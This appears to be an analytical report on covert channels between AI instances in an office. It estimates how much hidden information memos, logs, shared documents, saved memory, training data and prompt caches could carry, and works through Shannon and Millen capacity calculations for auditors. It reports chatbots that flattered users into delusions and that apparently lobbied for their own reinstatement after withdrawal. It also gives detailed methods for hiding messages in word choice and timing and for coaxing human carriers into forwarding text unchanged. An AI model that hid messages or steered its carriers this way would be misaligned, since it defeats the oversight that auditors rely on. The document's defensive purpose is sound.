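In *The impact of insufficient sleep on the serial reproduction of information* (Dickinson and Drummond, 2025), 155 young adults retold short stories straight after reading them. Depending on the group and the week, they lost on average between 18% and 30% of the details in the version they had just read. The key event in each story, which solved the main character's problem, usually survived better than the average detail. Participants lost more details after a week of five to six hours in bed a night than when they were well rested.

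A summary would remove nearly any pattern in A's choice of words, but a leak in the memo's meaning could survive. For example, if the memo mentions a Korean port, which narrows down the supplier, the summary would probably keep that detail, especially if the delay is the main news of the day.

Tone survives retelling better than wording does. In the chains that Breithaupt and colleagues studied, other people's ratings of how happy or sad a story was barely changed over three retellings. *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* (2018) reports that people also preserve how surprising a story is, even when they get the facts wrong. Dickinson and Drummond could only partly confirm this, since their participants' ratings of surprise dropped slightly at the third retelling. An office memo leaves less room for feeling than a story does, and the writer of an honest status report has little choice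 of tone. Still, A might be able to describe the same delay as a nuisance or as a crisis, so an auditor who expects summaries should include a row for tone in the matrix.

There is less evidence about whether the order of items survives. *Imagined versus Remembered Stories* (2022) found that when people retold stories from their own lives, the later versions were shorter and ran in a more predictable sequence than the first. A summariser might well put the items in a memo into a more predictable order too, which would remove an unusual order that A had chosen.

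All of these experiments probably overstate what an analyst would lose. The participants could not look back at the text, and Dickinson and Drummond did not pay them for accuracy. An analyst writing a summary usually has the memo open and can copy phrases from it. Some would have a chatbot write the summary instead. When an early version of ChatGPT was given the same stories as the human retellers, it cut the stories heavily in the first retelling and changed little in the second and third.

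The table compares the four ways of carrying the memo. The entries for pasting and summarising are based mainly on the measurements above, and those for retyping are mostly inferred.

| | Exact copy | Retyping | Light editing | Summary from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and layout | Mostly survive, except at the ends; layout depends on software | Unseen characters vanish and typing errors appear | Survive outside the edited passages | Lost |
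| Word choice | Survives | Mostly survives; odd words are at some risk | Survives outside the edited passages | More than half may be new |
| Order | Survives | Survives | Mostly survives | Drifts towards the expected order |
| Meaning | Survives | Survives, unless an error hits a name or number | Mostly survives | Main point and tone usually survive; some details vanish and others are invented |
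| Choice of what to pass on | Whole memo or selected items | As for copying, with a reason to keep it short | Editor may cut items | Depends on what the carrier remembers and finds important |

### What the carrier chooses to send

The last row differs from the others because the carrier makes a choice in every column, and people's choices follow their opinions. Adamic and colleagues rated the politics of people who posted different versions of the health care text, from −2 for very liberal to +2 for very conservative. People who posted versions close to the original averaged −0.87, while those who posted versions blaming "Obamacare" for rationing averaged 0.96. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (2020) summarises earlier research in which people told about a risk tended to pass on whatever fitted their first impression of it and to neglect the rest.

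A carrier with strong opinions is a noisy link for A, because A cannot be sure which items will get through. A carrier who follows a fixed rule, such as the analyst's habit of dropping unedited items, is a much better link. The ordinary good office practice of writing rules down and sticking to them can therefore make this kind of signal clearer.

### What delay removes

Timing channels between programs rely on differences far too small for a person to preserve. Suppose A finishes each memo either on time or five seconds late, and the analyst forwards it at a random moment in the following two hours. B can read the time of forwarding in the log, but the analyst's delay varies by thousands of seconds and hides the five-second difference. In theory B could average over many memos, but estimating the average delay to within about five seconds would take some 170,000 memos, or nearly 700 years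 at 250 a year.

B can still detect larger differences, such as whether a memo arrived at all and whether it came today or tomorrow. Each is a yes-or-no signal that carries at most one bit, and less once illness, holidays and busy afternoons add noise.

A fixed routine can also turn a small difference in timing into a large one. If the analyst collects finished memos at exactly four o'clock each day, every memo that A completes between nine and four goes out at the same time, and the log doesn't show when in that period A finished. But a memo completed at 4.01 waits until the next day. If A knows the time and the routine, it can delay a memo by 24 hours by finishing at 4.01 instead of 3.59. Collecting memos at irregular times would make the cutoff less predictable.

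The Reddit personas worked at a similar pace. One AI-written plan that Lopez decoded called for three short posts and one Reddit comment a day, and two longer articles a week. A person can keep to such a schedule but could hardly follow one measured in seconds.

### When the text asks to be carried

So far we have assumed that A can exploit the carrier's habits but not change them. A can also try to change them by including a request in its output. For example, it might write that the partners need the exact wording of the fourth paragraph, or that today's memo is urgent. If the analyst agrees, they paste the text instead of summarising it, and the wording survives.

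Requests of this kind seem to work on people. Nearly all of the Facebook texts that Adamic and colleagues studied contained a request to copy them. Versions with the phrase "paste if you agree" had on average 2.84 times as many copies as versions of the same text without it. This is a correlation, and some of those versions may have been popular for other reasons.

A chatbot that makes a request can also respond to the user's objections. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who brought articles and friends' accounts to a chatbot as evidence against its claims to be sentient. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that the discovery had put the user in danger. According to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations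 with chatbots left people highly confident in outlandish beliefs. The paper itself presents a mathematical model in which a chatbot that favours agreement can have this effect even on a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence.

Some users who believe a chatbot also do work for it. In about 30% of the cases that Lopez reports for CivAI, the user started a project such as a website or a campaign for AI rights. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, an OpenAI employee wrote that GPT-4o itself had clearly written many of the messages asking for its return.

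These are extreme cases, and the model matters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) cites tests from the summer of 2025 in which GPT-5 flattered users much less than GPT-4o and pushed back more. But an analyst can follow A's suggestion without believing that A is conscious. A request to keep a paragraph unchanged looks like an ordinary work instruction, and refusing it takes more effort than complying.

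An auditor who searches the memo for hidden codes will miss A's request, because it is in plain English and may not be in the memo. A could make it in the conversation where the analyst asked for the draft, and the shared log does not record that conversation. The auditor therefore needs a record of it too, and should look there for anything A says about what to forward, when, and in what form. In the matrix, such a request gives A an M in rows that otherwise belong to the analyst, such as the choice of items.

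AI agents appear to resist open persuasion once they have been warned about it. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions, the ideas almost stopped spreading. Without the warning, some of them spread through long chains of agents, though the content often became diluted as each agent reworded it. The experiments had no human carriers, so they don't show whether a similar warning would work on an analyst rushing to send a memo.

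## What can pass through logs, shared documents and training data?

A memo reaches B once, through an analyst who can read it first. Logs, shared documents and saved notes stay where A left them, so B can read them months later. Many people and programs have access to them, but hardly anyone reads them closely. If a company trains a new model on its old logs, something A wrote in March can affect an instance that first runs in October.

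### Logs that another instance reads

AI systems can produce far more text than people can check. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof came from a group of about 10,000 agents, which are instances that can use tools and work through long tasks on their own. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. A person reading one message a minute would need more than 22 years of full-time work to read them all.

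The agents could send messages only within their own group. Partway through, OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group, then put them in new prompts to the agents. This linked groups that had no direct connection. OpenAI intended the exchange, so it wasn't a covert channel. But an office creates the same kind of link when it has one instance summarise logs for another, and the summaries may pass on information that the office's policy doesn't allow.

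Even a log with no free text can carry a lot of information over time. The log in the example records each memo's length. If A can make a memo anywhere from 550 to 650 words long without anyone noticing, it can choose among 101 lengths. Each entry then carries about 6.7 bits, so 20 entries could hold the whole 128-bit key. Whenever the analyst trims a greeting, the entry for that memo is wrong.

B can count the words itself, but an instance that never receives the memos could get the same information from the log and read all 20 entries at once. To assess this risk, an auditor has to know who could read the log at any time while the company keeps it.

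### Shared documents and saved memory

B reads the current text of the planning document directly, not an analyst's summary that would remove A's wording. The order of the entries alone could carry a signal. Six entries can appear in 720 orders, so their order can carry up to about 9.5 bits.

Other employees also edit the document and may disturb what A has arranged. But if A can read the document, it can see and repair the damage. A usually doesn't find out what the analyst changed in the memo.

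Many document programs also keep earlier versions. If A types the supplier's name and deletes it a minute later, the name may remain in the edit history. If an administrator later gives B permission to open that history, B can read the name. An audit of permissions on the day A wrote it would have found nothing wrong.

Saved memory consists of notes that an AI product keeps from one conversation and loads into later ones. Lampson's rule that a confined program must keep nothing between calls would forbid it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, similarly keeps standing instructions for a project in a file called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* notes that edits to this file don't take effect mid-session. An instance that changes the file therefore affects later sessions, which may begin after it has stopped running.

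Saved memory can leak information without any hidden code. If the analyst uses A and B through one account with a shared memory, a note about the supplier's preferred delivery terms could appear in B's conversation without anyone copying it. Giving each instance its own memory would prevent this, though the analyst might have to explain the same things twice.

### Training on another model's output

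Companies sometimes train one model on text written by another. Alex Cloud and colleagues studied what else the new model picks up from that text and called the effect subliminal learning. They published the work as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers told a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to have a favourite animal or tree, then had it produce only numbers. They trained a student model on those numbers. When questioned, the student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

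A filter kept the animals' names out of the training data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used the same basic design with smaller models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They discarded every answer that was badly formatted or contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators. Cloud and colleagues also saw the effect when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In another test, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it behaved in harmful ways. Its student also produced harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

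Cloud and colleagues' 2025 summary, quoted in Schneier's *Subliminal Learning in AIs* (2025), says subliminal learning occurs only when the teacher and student were developed from the same base model. The 2026 press release says it "mainly" occurs in that case. A and B therefore probably can't use this channel if they run on unrelated models, but companies often use one model for many jobs.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the result. It assumes that the teacher and student start with identical parameters (the numbers inside a network that determine its behaviour) and that one small training step then changes the teacher. If the student takes one sufficiently small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, its parameters cannot move away from the teacher's and will generally move closer, whatever the outputs are about. The theorem doesn't guarantee the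 results of the animal experiments, because real training takes many steps and the teachers in those experiments differed from their students only in their instructions.

Results from Nief and colleagues suggest that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. How well a preference passed depended heavily on the add-on's size, called its rank. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't pass at any rank they tried. When they trained all of the model's parameters instead, the effect disappeared.

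The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 97.9% of answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 0.9% under a different one. This may not protect a company much, because it may well use the same system prompt when training a model for a particular job and when putting it to work.

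Nief and colleagues could study only models with public parameters. They couldn't explain why Cloud and colleagues found stronger and more consistent effects with OpenAI's training service, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it works. "Artifact" may be too strong a word for those results.

One commenter on Schneier's post called subliminal learning a convoluted form of steganography, with the base model as the shared key. The comparison explains why a person reading the numbers notices nothing hidden in them, but in steganography the sender also chooses the message. In these studies, the researchers chose the trait, and the student became more likely to give certain answers. Neither study showed a teacher choosing a message, such as a supplier's number, and a student recovering it.

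Nief and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 50 questions to measure a single preference. Preferences would also make an unreliable code, because some pass between models and others don't. The evidence so far is of a tendency passing from one model to another, so for the company in the example, an unwanted habit in B is a more realistic concern than the loss of the key.

Ordinary text in training data is a separate risk. If the logs name the supplier and nobody removes the name, a model trained on them may repeat it. A filter can catch a name more easily than an idea that can be worded in many ways.

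### The Navier–Stokes dispute

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof led to a dispute over whether ideas could have reached the model that produced it through a route of this kind. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. Buckmaster put drafts of that work into Codex, and the dispute is about whether they influenced the model.

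Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, published in September 2026, reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge were studying whether a fluid can reach infinite speed when a smooth outside force acts on it. On August 15, they found such a case for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI started its own effort on September 1 and also used a smooth force, for the Navier–Stokes equations. Buckmaster called this "a bright red flag" because he knew of almost nobody else working on that approach. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on his Codex sessions and says he got no answer. He also said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he wasn't accusing anyone.

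OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considered this unlikely. The company also pointed out that the proofs differ. For example, its agents solved the Euler problem without an outside force, while Buckmaster and Alpöge used one.

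OpenAI later made a stronger statement to the New York Times, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. The company said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training. That period includes the August breakthrough but not the whole project, and Buckmaster had been putting drafts into Codex throughout. The two statements are compatible if any data that helped came from before July.

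The model could have reached the shared approach without the drafts. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed it before Buckmaster and Alpöge took it up, and OpenAI's agents could search a saved copy of the internet. The official statement of the prize problem also includes versions with an outside force, and OpenAI assigned different versions to different groups of agents. None of this proves that the model reached the idea without the drafts.

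The public evidence cannot settle the question. An investigator would need a record of which user data went into each version of the model, and when. De-identified data would be hard to trace to an author, but it could still contain the author's mathematical method.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on the drafts. That may depend on whether Buckmaster used Codex under an enterprise agreement or as an ordinary consumer, which Live Science couldn't establish. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster and Alpöge thought their prompts were private. If the terms allowed training, any influence would have passed through a permitted channel, whatever the users believed.

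Some information certainly reached OpenAI by rumour. The company says it started work because it heard that two of the famous prize problems had been solved, and later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Knowing that a problem can be solved is useful even without the solution, and an audit of training data would not have found this leak.

### Shared prompt caches

Two instances can also affect each other through the service that runs them, without a carrier or a shared document. A language model has to process a prompt before it can start its answer. To save time, many services keep a prompt cache, which stores the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt so that they can be reused when another prompt begins with the same text. If customers share the cache, an unusually fast response can reveal that somebody else recently sent the same text.

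Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 services for this problem in September and October 2024 (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, up to 25 times. They then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another account and measured how long the service took to respond. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for new random prompts, and counted a difference as caching only if the statistical evidence was very strong.

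Researchers found caching at eight of the 17 companies they tested. Seven, including OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, had at least one model whose cache all customers shared. The researchers reported their findings to the companies in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days to respond before publishing. At least five companies made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. A test cost less than $10, so auditors can afford to repeat it.

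Gu and colleagues could often tell whether someone had sent a particular text, but they couldn't reconstruct an unknown one, because a single wrong guess makes the rest of the search fail. Each guess also puts the guessed text in the cache, so testing it again may detect only the first attempt. Others have reported more success under test conditions. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) gives a 100% success rate for three attacks, but *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) gives 62% exact recovery of medical prompts for one of them.

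Two cooperating instances have an easier task than a spy, because the receiver can know in advance which text to look for. How much they can send depends on how busy the service is. Abu Bakar measured response times on a server that other people were also using. The cached prompt was faster than the uncached one in 79% of pairs, compared with the 50% that guessing would give. When two additional programs kept the server busy, the figure fell to 63%.

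If the receiver uses each pair to decide between two equally likely signals, and the errors are independent, each pair carries about 0.26 bits at 79% accuracy and about 0.05 bits at 63%. Sending the supplier's identity would then take at least 16 pairs on the quieter server and nearly 80 on the busier one. Abu Bakar doesn't recommend heavy traffic as a defence, and tests with different server software were inconclusive.

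Current services may make timing unnecessary for a program that can see how many tokens came from the cache. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and OpenAI's guide to the same feature explain that the response reports this number. The signal can still fail, for example if OpenAI sends the second request to a machine that doesn't hold the stored text.

The text also stays in the cache only briefly. Anthropic keeps it for five minutes by default, with a one-hour option. OpenAI keeps it for at least 30 minutes on its newer models, with a 12-hour option, and for up to 24 hours on some older ones.

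According to *Mirage* (2026), the most direct defence is to stop customers from reusing one another's stored text. *Governing the KV Cache* traces the problem to caches that identify each entry only by its text, and proposes identifying it by user as well. But A and B work for the same company, so a service may treat them as the same user.

The company therefore has to separate them itself. Anthropic keeps a separate cache for each workspace (a division within a customer's organisation), but on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud it keeps one for each organisation. OpenAI lets developers assign separate keys to different users and says this helps to prevent "cache-hit probing".

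In the example, B cannot use this channel because it has no clock and doesn't send its own requests to the service. An agent that can run programs might be able to read a clock and send its own requests.

### Ranking the channels

The ranking below starts with the channels that are most likely to carry the supplier's identity or the key and are hardest to close. It is a judgement about the example, where the analyst usually pastes the memo. Most of the rates are rough upper estimates, not measurements. The rate for word choice assumes one free yes-or-no choice in every ten words. Requests to the carrier have no row because they help other signals survive.

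| Rank | Channel | Does it survive normal handling? | Who can read it? | Rough rate | How easily can the company close it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Word choice in the memo | Yes, if pasted or lightly edited; a summary removes most of it | B and anyone else who receives the memo | 60 bits per memo | Hard: someone has to rewrite the memo |
| 2 | Meaning and tone of the memo | Usually, even in a summary | B and anyone else who receives the memo | A few bits per fact | Hard: someone has to judge what each fact gives away |
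| 3 | Current text of the shared document | Until someone changes it, and A may restore it | B and everyone with access | About 10 bits from order alone; more from wording | Moderate: B needs a separate document |
| 4 | Saved memory | Yes | Any later conversation that loads it | Whole sentences per note | Easy: separate the memories or turn them off |
| 5 | Log entries | Yes, for as long as the company keeps them | Anyone with access to the log | About 7 bits per entry from length | Fairly easy: record less or restrict access |
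| 6 | Which items go forward | Yes, even if the analyst rewrites them | B and readers of the log | Up to 6 bits per day | Easy: always send all six |
| 7 | Characters and layout of the memo | Often, if pasted; no, if retyped or summarised | B and anyone else who receives the memo | Tens of bits per memo | Easy: standardise the formatting |
| 8 | Order of items in the memo | Yes, unless the analyst summarises it | B and anyone else who receives the memo | Up to 9.5 bits per memo | Easy: use a fixed order |
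| 9 | Edit history | Yes, including deleted text | People with permission; B only indirectly | Whole sentences if B gains access | Easy for direct access; the analyst's selection rule needs a separate fix |
| 10 | Ordinary text in training data | Yes, if filters miss it | Users of the new model | Unknown | Easy before training, hard afterwards |
| 11 | Shared prompt cache | For minutes or hours | Programs that use the same cache | 0.05–0.26 bits per timed pair; up to 1 bit per check if the service reports cache use | Easy: separate the caches |
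| 12 | Time of forwarding | Only differences of hours or days | B and readers of the log | At most 1 bit per day from a one-day delay | Fairly easy: hold memos and send them on a fixed schedule |
| 13 | Tendencies passed on in training | Sometimes, even after filtering | Models trained on the text, mainly those with the same base model | One tendency per training run; no chosen messages shown | Easy: keep A's output out of B's training data |

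## How is the capacity of a channel calculated?

Counting A's choices gives a quick estimate of a channel's capacity, such as 9.5 bits for the order of the memo's six items. The capacity is lower if the analyst rearranges some memos, and the daily rate also depends on how long each signal takes. Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory accounts for both.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

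Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is before a message arrives. If a source sends message *i* with probability *pᵢ*, its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Suppose A always opens the memo with either deliveries or the budget. If both are equally likely, the entropy of the opening is 1 bit. If A opens with deliveries nine times out of ten, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because B can usually guess the opening before reading it.

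Mutual information measures how much the received message reveals about the sent one:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here X is the opening A wrote and Y is the opening B receives. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X, and it comes from noise. Suppose the analyst swaps the two items in one memo out of ten, for reasons unrelated to A. H(Y|X) is then 0.47 bits. If A uses both openings equally often, H(Y) is 1 bit and each memo carries 0.53 bits about A's choice. If A opens with deliveries nine times out of ten, each memo carries 0.21 bits.

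Capacity is the highest mutual information that A can reach by changing how often it uses each message. In this example, it is 0.53 bits per memo.

Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* analyzes a computer version of this channel. The machine has two states, and any user can enter a command that switches it to the other state. The sender signals by flipping the state or leaving it alone, and the receiver then looks at it, but a third user may have flipped it too. The receiver learns one bit from each look if they know what the third user did, but learns nothing if they don't know and the third user is equally likely to have flipped the state an odd or an even number of times.

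The capacity therefore depends on everyone who uses the machine, which in the office includes the analyst. If the analyst swapped the items in half of the memos at random, this would reduce the capacity to zero. Swapping them in every memo would not reduce it at all, because B could reverse the code.

### Signals that take different times

In 1989, Millen proposed a way to calculate the capacity of a noiseless channel whose signals take different amounts of time. The National Computer Security Center describes the method in its guide. If N(t) is the number of different signal sequences that last exactly *t*, the capacity is the value that log₂ N(t) / t approaches as *t* grows.

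Suppose A can cause a memo to go forward after either one day or two, and the next signal can begin only after that. A sequence lasting *t* days starts either with a one-day signal, which leaves *t* − 1 days, or with a two-day signal, which leaves *t* − 2. So

N(t) = N(t−1) + N(t−2)

For one to seven days, the counts are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21. In the long run, they grow by a constant factor *x* per day. Putting *xᵗ* in place of N(t) and dividing by *xᵗ* gives

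x⁻¹ + x⁻² = 1

The largest solution is 1.618, so the capacity is log₂ 1.618 = 0.694 bits per day. The same method works for any set of signals that A can send in any order. If the signals take times *t*₁, *t*₂, and so on, the capacity is log₂ *x*, where *x* is the largest solution of *x*^(−*t*₁) + *x*^(−*t*₂) + … = 1.

At this rate, A needs about 6 working days to send the supplier's identity and about 184, or nearly nine months, to send the key. These figures are long-run averages. Only 13 sequences last exactly six days, so a signal of fixed length needs seven days to distinguish 16 suppliers. For the key, a fixed-length signal takes only two days longer than the average.

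Each additional signal A can use adds less capacity than the last. Adding a three-day signal raises the capacity to 0.88 bits per day. If A can hold a memo for any number of days, the capacity is exactly 1 bit per day, because each day a memo either arrives or doesn't.

### Two channels in Secure Xenix

In an operating system, the time a signal takes often depends on the signal before it. The guide's main example is the inode table in Secure Xenix, which can hold only a limited number of files in use. The sender signals a 1 by filling the table and a 0 by leaving room in it. The receiver tries to open a file and sees whether the attempt succeeds.

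On the guide's test computer, a 1 takes 18 milliseconds if the table is already full and 30 if the sender has to fill it. A 0 takes 18.2 milliseconds if the table already has room and 18.4 if the sender has to make some. Each of the two states has its own equation for N(t), and combining them gives

x⁻³⁶·² − x⁻¹⁸ − x⁻¹⁸·² + 1 − x⁻⁴⁸·⁴ = 0

The largest root is about 1.03356, which gives 0.04763 bits per millisecond, or 47.63 bits per second.

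Tsai and Gligor published a simpler formula in 1988. It assumes that 0s and 1s are equally common and amounts to dividing one bit by the average time per signal. The four times above average 21.15 milliseconds, so the formula gives 47.28 bits per second, which is less than 1% below Millen's result.

The two methods give quite different results when one signal takes much longer than the other. In another Secure Xenix channel, the receiver tries to delete a directory, which works only if the sender has left it empty. A failed attempt takes about three seconds to signal, and a successful one takes less than half a second. Tsai and Gligor's formula gives 0.572 bits per second. The guide's equation for Millen's method gives 0.744, which is 30% more, because the sender can save time by using the quick signal more often. The guide prints 0.512, but this must be a mistake, since the maximum can't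 be lower than the rate of one way of using the channel.

In Secure Xenix, the two methods differed by at most 20% when a 0 and a 1 took similar times. The National Computer Security Center warns that they may differ much more after a developer adds a delay to only some of the operations. For the memo that goes forward after one or two days, the simple formula gives 0.67 bits per day and Millen's method gives 0.69. If the longer wait were ten days, the simple formula would give 0.18 and Millen's method 0.26. An auditor who needs a maximum should therefore use Millen's method, which also requires a realistic account of how the channel would work.

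Both methods assume that nothing interferes with the channel and that the two sides lose no time synchronising. Other programs can reduce the rate by up to about 75%, but the guide tells analysts to ignore this when they calculate the maximum, because the other programs may not be running.

### How much a memo can hide

In *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems*, Shieh (1999) examined how many bits a sender should pack into one turn. In one channel, the sender raises a counter and the receiver reads it. Sending three bits at once takes up to seven increases, but it avoids switching between the two programs for each bit. The longer a switch takes compared with an increase, the more bits the sender should pack into each turn.

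A daily memo is an extreme case, because each turn takes a day while choosing one word over another takes A almost no time. The wording can therefore carry far more information than the timing.

How much the wording can carry depends on how well A has to hide the message. Hiding is perfect if memos with a hidden message have exactly the same probability distribution as memos without one. A language model normally makes many random choices as it writes, and a hidden message can only replace those choices. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) builds on a theorem that a hidden message can carry no more information than the entropy of the text. The paper adds that existing methods can come close to this limit if nobody changes the text.

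If ordinary text has an entropy of 1 bit per token, an 800-token memo can hide at most 800 bits. That is enough for six 128-bit keys or 200 copies of the supplier's identity.

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) provides measurements to replace the assumed figure. Three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, each wrote 100 answers to each of 100 prompts for every task. At each step, the model chose at random among its 100 most likely tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. The paper reports the effective number of choices per token, whose base-2 logarithm is the entropy in bits. The table covers the model versions trained to follow instructions.

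| Task | Bits per token | Bits in 800 tokens | Whole 128-bit keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 0.06–0.34 | 45–276 | 0–2 |
| Mathematics | 0.21–0.82 | 171–652 | 1–5 |
| Sentence completion | 0.75–1.21 | 599–971 | 4–7 |
| Stories | 1.15–1.55 | 920–1,241 | 7–9 |

These tasks differ from writing a status memo, which has to stick to the facts and so probably leaves less freedom than a story. A figure of 1 bit per token may therefore be somewhat high for a memo. But even at the lowest figure for mathematics, one memo could hold the whole key.

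Larger models don't necessarily leave less room than this. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) tested two instruction-following models with 70 billion parameters on science and mathematics questions, using settings that favour likely tokens. They had about 1.23 and 1.28 effective choices per token, or 0.30 and 0.36 bits. At these rates, 800 tokens could hold one whole key and two whole keys respectively. The strongest models at the end of 2026 are much more capable than any of these, so an auditor would have to measure them separately.

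Fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, usually reduces the entropy per token. In Llama's stories, the entropy fell from 2.89 bits per token to 1.55. But fine-tuned models also tend to write more. The entropy of a whole story by Gemma rose by 29%, even though the entropy per token fell. The limit for a memo therefore depends on its maximum length as well as the model.

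These figures also assume a checker who knows A's model and prompt. A can send more bits past an analyst who expects only normal English. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models can compress Wikipedia text to about a tenth of its size, or roughly 0.8 bits per character. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) gives an average of about 4.7 characters per token for news articles. Together, these figures imply about 3.8 bits per token, or 3,000 bits in the memo. If the text didn't have to make sense, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would allow more than 13,000 bits, but even a careless analyst would notice.

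### The carrier's step caps the route

An 800-bit memo doesn't guarantee that B receives 800 bits. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, covers messages that pass through an intermediate step. Let X be A's hidden message, Y the text A writes and Z the text the analyst delivers. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y) and I(X;Z) ≤ I(Y;Z)

However capable B is, it therefore can't learn more about the message than A put into the text, or recover information that the analyst has removed. The capacity of the whole route is at most that of the step with the lowest capacity.

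Suppose the analyst replaces the memo with a form that marks each of the six items green, amber or red. The form can be filled in 729 ways, so each delivery carries at most 9.5 bits, whatever A wrote. The supplier's identity still fits on one form, but the key needs at least 14 forms. An auditor can calculate this limit without knowing the model's probabilities.

The route may carry less than the step with the lowest capacity. If the analyst swaps the first two items in one memo out of ten and a colleague then independently does the same, 18% of the memos reach B with the items swapped. Each step alone has a capacity of 0.53 bits per memo, but the two together have a capacity of only 0.32.

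The 9.5-bit limit applies only to what passes through the analyst. B also reads the planning document and the log directly, and the form doesn't limit those channels. The auditor also has to consider everything the analyst might do. For example, the limit no longer applies if A can persuade the analyst to attach the original memo "for reference".

### Noise and error correction

Shannon proved that a sender using long enough codes can make errors arbitrarily rare at any rate below capacity, and that no code can do this above capacity.

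Suppose A sends the supplier's four bits through the order of the first two items in each memo, and the analyst swaps those items in one memo in ten. If A sends one bit per memo, B gets all four right 66% of the time. If A repeats each bit in three memos and B takes the majority, the message takes 12 memos and B gets all four bits right 89% of the time. Repeating each bit in five memos raises this to 97% but takes 20 memos, a working month.

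Repetition is an inefficient code. At capacity, four bits would take about seven and a half memos, but A can approach that rate only by encoding a much longer message as a whole. A also has to decide in advance how much to repeat, since it usually can't see what B received.

### Adding channels together

A can use several channels at once. The guide recommends estimating their combined rate by adding their bandwidths. It notes that the American criteria don't require analysts to consider combinations of channels, but says these combinations matter when judging the threat in a particular setting.

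For noiseless channels, the sum of the separate capacities is an upper limit on the combined capacity. Shieh gives an example in which one operation checks three resources in order and stops at the first failure. The receiver can see only four outcomes: a failure at the first, second or third check, or no failure. The operation therefore carries 2 bits, whereas three independent yes-or-no signals would have eight outcomes and carry 3 bits.

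The memo's two channels overlap in the same way. Choosing which of the six items go forward can carry 6 bits, and ordering all six can carry 9.5, but only the items that go forward have a place in the order. There are 1,957 ways to choose any number of the items, from none to all six, and put them in order. The two channels together therefore carry at most 10.9 bits, which is less than the 15.5 you get by adding their separate capacities.

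With noise, adding the capacities of separate records can give too low a total. Suppose the analyst swaps the first two items in half of the memos at random. B then learns nothing about A's message from the order alone, or from a list of the swapped memos alone. With both, B can undo every swap and read one bit per memo. An auditor who assessed the memos and the list separately would calculate a total capacity of zero. Records affected by the same noise therefore need to go into one calculation.

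### Leaks that happen once

A long-run rate makes sense only for a channel that A can keep using. The guide calls a channel transient if it passes a fixed amount of information and then stops. If A hides 800 bits in one memo and never does so again, the average over a year is about 0.000025 bits per second, even though B could have received all six keys.

For a leak of this kind, the auditor should record the total number of bits instead. Examples are a note in saved memory or an edit history that B can open for one afternoon. The guide says that transient channels deserve analysis if they can leak a large volume of data, but what counts as large depends on the secret, and the supplier's identity is only four bits.

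### Three rates that people confuse

An **upper bound** is a limit that no scheme can exceed, though perhaps no scheme reaches it. The 800 bits per memo is one example. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) calculate another for a system that checks a model's output. They take the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens the system would accept at each position, then add up the results. They expect real leaks to be much smaller than this total.

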